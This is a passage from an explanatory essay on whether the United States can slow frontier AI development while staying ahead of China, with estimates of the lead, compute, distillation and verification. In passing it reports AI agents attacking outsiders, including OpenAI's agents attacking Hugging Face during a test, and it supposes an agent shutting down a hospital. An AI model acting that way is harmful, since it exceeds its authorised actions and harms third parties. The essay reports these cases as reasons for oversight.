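The investor David Sacks raises another American objection, unrelated to China. He argues that the leading companies can slow down without anyone's permission, and that the threat of lawsuits already makes unsafe AI expensive. Sinha replies that a court can act only after the harm is done. He also rejects the idea that customers will discipline the companies by leaving, since the outsiders the agents attacked weren't customers.

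The Chinese press was hostile. China Daily had accused Amodei of seeking profit, and the Global Times, another state newspaper, described his essay as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The complaint has some basis, because Amodei also wants tighter limits on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and hopes these will widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Beijing will not see much restraint in a slowdown that comes with measures to hold China further back.

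Bauschard points out that one country could have the best model at mathematics while the other had more AI in its factories, but everyone in this exchange talks about the lead as if it were a single thing. The estimates that follow mostly measure how good each country's best models are, which is only part of what worries Bessent.

### How far behind China is

In December 2026 an analysis in ChinaTalk put China about six to seven months behind the United States. It estimated that the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months if Chinese companies could not follow American work so closely.

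The smaller figure is close to that of Epoch AI, a research group that compared release dates and found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. But American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's analyst would add two months to the gap to account for this.

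The larger figure is based on computing power, or compute. IFP, an American policy institute, estimates that the top American laboratories have about sixteen times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The past relationship between compute and abilities suggests that this should give a lead of about thirteen months. IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about six and a half of those months by distillation, which leaves a lead of about six and a half months, close to Epoch's figure.

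Two different methods roughly agree, which is encouraging, but the agreement is fragile. If American companies really are nine months ahead, either distillation helps China less than IFP thinks, or the gap without distillation would be more than fifteen months. IFP's estimate of how much distillation helps also rests on little evidence, some of it from experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek ran on its R1 model.

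Amodei wants an extra year or two, but by his own rule a lead of six or seven months would be too short to allow that. He needs the lead to grow, Beijing to agree to a limit, or China to slow down when the United States does.

### Why the follower might slow down too

ChinaTalk compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to face less wind. Besides using distillation, a company a few months behind can copy proven methods, buy training data after its price has fallen, read what American researchers publish, or benefit from spying. If the leader slows down, followers have less to copy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the same argument to support a US slowdown before any international agreement.

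Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and cuts its development to half speed. If China continues at full speed, it catches up after fourteen months. If China slows to three-quarters speed because it has less to copy, it catches up after twenty-eight months, so the United States could slow down for the year or two that Amodei wants and still be ahead. Nobody knows whether China would slow by a quarter, by half or hardly at all.

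The argument works less well for a complete stop, because Chinese companies could still learn from American models already on the market and might close most of the gap at nearly their usual speed. They would lose this help only after they caught up.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies try to learn from American models in this way. ChinaTalk cites Anthropic's February report of 16 million exchanges between Chinese companies and its models. About 13 million came from a MiniMax campaign that focused on getting AI to write software by itself. In September, Anthropic described an Alibaba campaign with 151 million exchanges. Anthropic is accusing its competitors, however, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they learned.

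American companies now hide their models' full reasoning to make copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects them to find ways around the defences. But the steps a model takes when it writes and tests code usually remain visible, and a Chinese company can train on those. If the defences hold, China will fall further behind, and Amodei's rule will then allow a longer slowdown.

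Some people think Chinese companies use their chips efficiently enough not to need this help. Kumari cites a Fortune report that Chinese models could handle about 75 per cent of engineering tasks on one company's platform at around a fifth of the cost of American models, which shows they are good value for ordinary work. ChinaTalk's analyst doubts that efficiency would let Chinese companies reach the frontier on their own, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and should find more of the efficiency improvements themselves.

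### Limits on inputs and delays in release

A government could slow AI by limiting inputs such as the compute companies use for research or their use of AI to automate that research. Models' abilities would then grow more slowly, which would shrink the country's lead. But the lead may shrink less than people expect, because each improvement in ability requires multiplying the amount of compute.

IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much lead the United States would lose by giving up compute. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if it provides a thirteen-month lead, each doubling provides a little over three months. American laboratories would lose about three months of lead if they gave up half their compute, and six and a half if they gave up three-quarters. The larger cut would leave a lead of six and a half months, before counting what China gains by following. That lead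 would disappear if China still gained six and a half months by following, but about three months would remain if China gained only half of whatever gap there was.

Alternatively, a government could let companies keep building but require them to test each model for longer before release. ChinaTalk's analyst does not count this as pacing, since the models' abilities would grow as fast as before. Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from new models, so the true gap might stay the same or widen.

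However, a release delay would make China appear to catch up. Because Epoch dates models by their public release, a six-month delay could make a seven-month gap look like one month, even if the pace of development inside the laboratories had not changed. Politicians who already fear China would probably demand an end to the delay.

Delaying a model's release also does little about the dangers that prompted Amodei to write. A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but described something quite different from what Amodei had proposed. He said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

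In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added detail, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. As a small first experiment, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training any new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait per generation of models is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car rather than slow down a little. He supposes, optimistically, that there are six more generations before AI reaches a critical level, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

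That is less than half of a six-month lead, so the United States could wait longer under Amodei's rule. Anthropic has less room to wait than the country as a whole, though, because its nearest competitors are American. A law that applied to all of these companies would remove this difficulty, which gives Amodei a good reason to want one.

### The argument from computing power

Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organisation, thinks measuring the US lead in months misses the main American advantage, which is compute. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Pacing, as he defines it, means running AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to use existing models.

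Parrack first questions whether pacing would cause much delay. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. Slowing down would also give companies time to improve their security, and a country has little lead if spies can quickly copy its models.

His main argument is that more compute makes research faster. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The speedup is close to the square root of 3.5, so he is assuming strongly diminishing returns from adding chips. On these figures, the American laboratory could match its counterpart's speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security or serving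 customers.

Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and each uses 0.5 for research, China has 0.5 left to run models and the United States has 8.5, or seventeen times as much. Parrack thinks this advantage would matter even if the two countries' models were equally good, because the United States could put many more AI workers into its economy and armed forces.

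The compute estimates differ widely, partly because they compare different things. The last column of the table applies IFP's rate of thirteen months for a sixteenfold advantage to each estimate.

| What the estimate compares | American advantage in compute | Lead at IFP's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top laboratories in each country (IFP) | 16 times | 13 months |
| The two countries as a whole (Parrack) | 9 times | About 10 months |
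| One leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart (Parrack) | 3.5 times | About 6 months |

Kumari, citing a White House report via Fortune, puts the United States' share of the world's compute at 74 per cent. A nine-to-one advantage would then put China's share at about 8 per cent, which is plausible. But even if the national figure is right, it does not show how much compute each country could or would devote to research. Parrack calls his analysis preliminary.

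One of the three objections he considers is that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. If five American companies each had a fifth of the American total, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project using all of China's compute, and on the square-root rule it would work about a third faster. Pooling would take chips away from ordinary Chinese businesses, but it would remove much of the American advantage that makes pacing look feasible.

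Another objection is that export controls might fail. A slowdown gives smugglers and China's own chipmakers more time. If the American compute advantage fell from nine to four and a half, the United States would lose about three months of lead at IFP's rate. A large compute advantage therefore supports a one-year slowdown better than a ten-year one.

The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident, which is easy to imagine because analysts disagree by two months about how large the lead is. Suppose it fell three months behind. A laboratory that worked 1.9 times as fast, as Parrack estimates, would catch up in a little over three months. But that estimate assumes equally good models, and in this case the Chinese would have better ones helping with their research. If AI is speeding up research as much as Amodei fears, the American advantage in compute could shrink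 while the country was trying to catch up.

### What a mutual limit could verify

An agreement with China would avoid most of these problems if both sides could trust it. Kumari reports that Amodei thinks any agreement would need strong verification, or would have to be limited enough that cheating would not give either side a decisive military advantage. He describes several possible agreements, starting with a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI, such as helping to make biological weapons. Further steps would be to test models for acute risks, create a global standards body and limit how fast AI improves itself. A limit on the overall rate of progress would be much harder, because the temptation to cheat could be enormous.

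Chips are probably the easiest part to check, since only a few factories make the most advanced ones and inspectors could count what they ship. Smuggling makes the count less reliable, and a company can rent chips in another country. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need big buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. An outside observer could estimate how much computing a site can do.

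It is much harder to find out what the computers are doing. Sinha notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not ban underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Amodei offers the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missile forces, as a model for limiting AI self-improvement. Satellites could count missiles, but Sinha objects that nobody can measure the rate of self-improvement from outside.

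Inspectors inside the building could learn more from its records, but they would still struggle to tell whether a company had slowed down. In much of modern training, a model attempts tasks and a program scores its answers, so most of the work resembles ordinary use. A company can also spread training across several sites. Some progress comes from better methods, which leave no physical trace until somebody uses them. Inspectors who knew enough to be sure what a company was doing might also learn enough to copy it, as the American government feared when it rejected inspections for germ weapons.

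The civilian uses of AI make limits harder to design. A limit on every advanced chip would be fairly easy to check, but it would also restrict hospitals, factories and ordinary businesses. Limiting only research would spare them, but a company could break the limit by switching chips from serving customers to training. Parrack's version of pacing has the same weakness, because the United States would keep up to seventeen times as much compute as China for deployment, and Beijing would have to trust that none of it was going into research.

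Embedded evaluators could help because they would see the work. Amodei cites bank examiners as a precedent, but Sinha points out that bank examiners work for the government, while AI companies would invite and pay their own evaluators and keep a narrow power to censor the evaluators' reports. Sacks adds that METR, the evaluator Amodei names, shares investors and staff with Anthropic. Even if METR is honest, Beijing is unlikely to trust an evaluator chosen by an American company to confirm that the company has slowed down.

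IFP recommends that the American government use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on AI and to write joint guidelines on managing rapid progress. It also wants national AI institutes in several countries to develop the technical means of verification. Governments could begin this work without promising to slow down, and they would need the results to make such a promise credible to the other side.

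### The US–China dialogue

The talks came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September. On September 25 the White House announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, except that China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place in November.

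Neither government agreed to slow down. The incident channel had no start date, and according to the Greek outlet InfoCom, the governments had not said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on when to share those reports.

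Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said these modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

It is not clear whether the exchange due by November took place. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a November 11 report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a speech in which Bessent said the United States had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue". He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command of them. He described the channel as still being set up, and the report does not mention a meeting.

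A channel like this could be useful even before any limit exists. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital by accident, a quick explanation might prevent Beijing from treating it as an attack. Regular contact could also help each government judge how much the other fears losing control of AI. In Roussel and colleagues' model of the race, a state that is behind keeps racing until it fears disaster enough to stop. Sinha, who uses that model to criticise Amodei's first essay, counts three paragraphs in it on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

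### Moral and strategic arguments for pacing

Amodei's reasons for slowing down are largely moral. He thinks careless development could do enormous harm to people who never agreed to the risk, and that society should have a say in how companies use the technology. His reasons for limiting the slowdown are moral as well as strategic, since he believes Chinese dominance would be a disaster for people in democracies and elsewhere. Most people in the debate over pacing also hold positions that are both moral and strategic.

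Parrack assumes that pacing AI is a good idea on safety grounds and asks only whether the United States can do it without compromising its national security. This is a sensible way to persuade an official who cares mainly about China, and Parrack can use it without sharing that official's priorities.

Anyone who argues that pacing is acceptable because it preserves the lead concedes that pacing may be unacceptable if it loses the lead. Under Amodei's rule, a country with a seven-month lead may slow by seven months, but a country with no lead may not slow alone. Yet a model is just as hard to control when a Chinese company has an equally good one. Two equally matched countries would have at least as much reason to fear an accident as a country with a lead, but under the rule both would have to keep going unless they reached an agreement.

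The argument also gives China no reason to slow down. A Chinese official who accepted Amodei's reasoning would conclude that China should hurry, because it has no lead to use up by slowing down. Bauschard shares Katzke and Futerman's worry that Beijing might attack before the United States gained an overwhelming lead.

Advocates of pacing can reply that they have conceded very little in practice. The United States has not yet slowed down much, and if ChinaTalk and Parrack are roughly right, it could slow down considerably before the limit mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He is less impressed by Anthropic's strategy of leading the race to set a good example, because he thinks it encourages other companies to race too.

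Who does the deliberating also matters. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and he denies that any particular future for AI is inevitable. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the head of the company he thinks is winning. Amodei's call for legislation in November partly addresses this objection, although a law based on his principles would still start from Anthropic's view of what is safe and practical.

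Amodei has made one commitment that makes no exception for a Chinese lead. In his second essay he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic would decide when that point had come, and it had dropped its formal promise to pause nine months before the essay.
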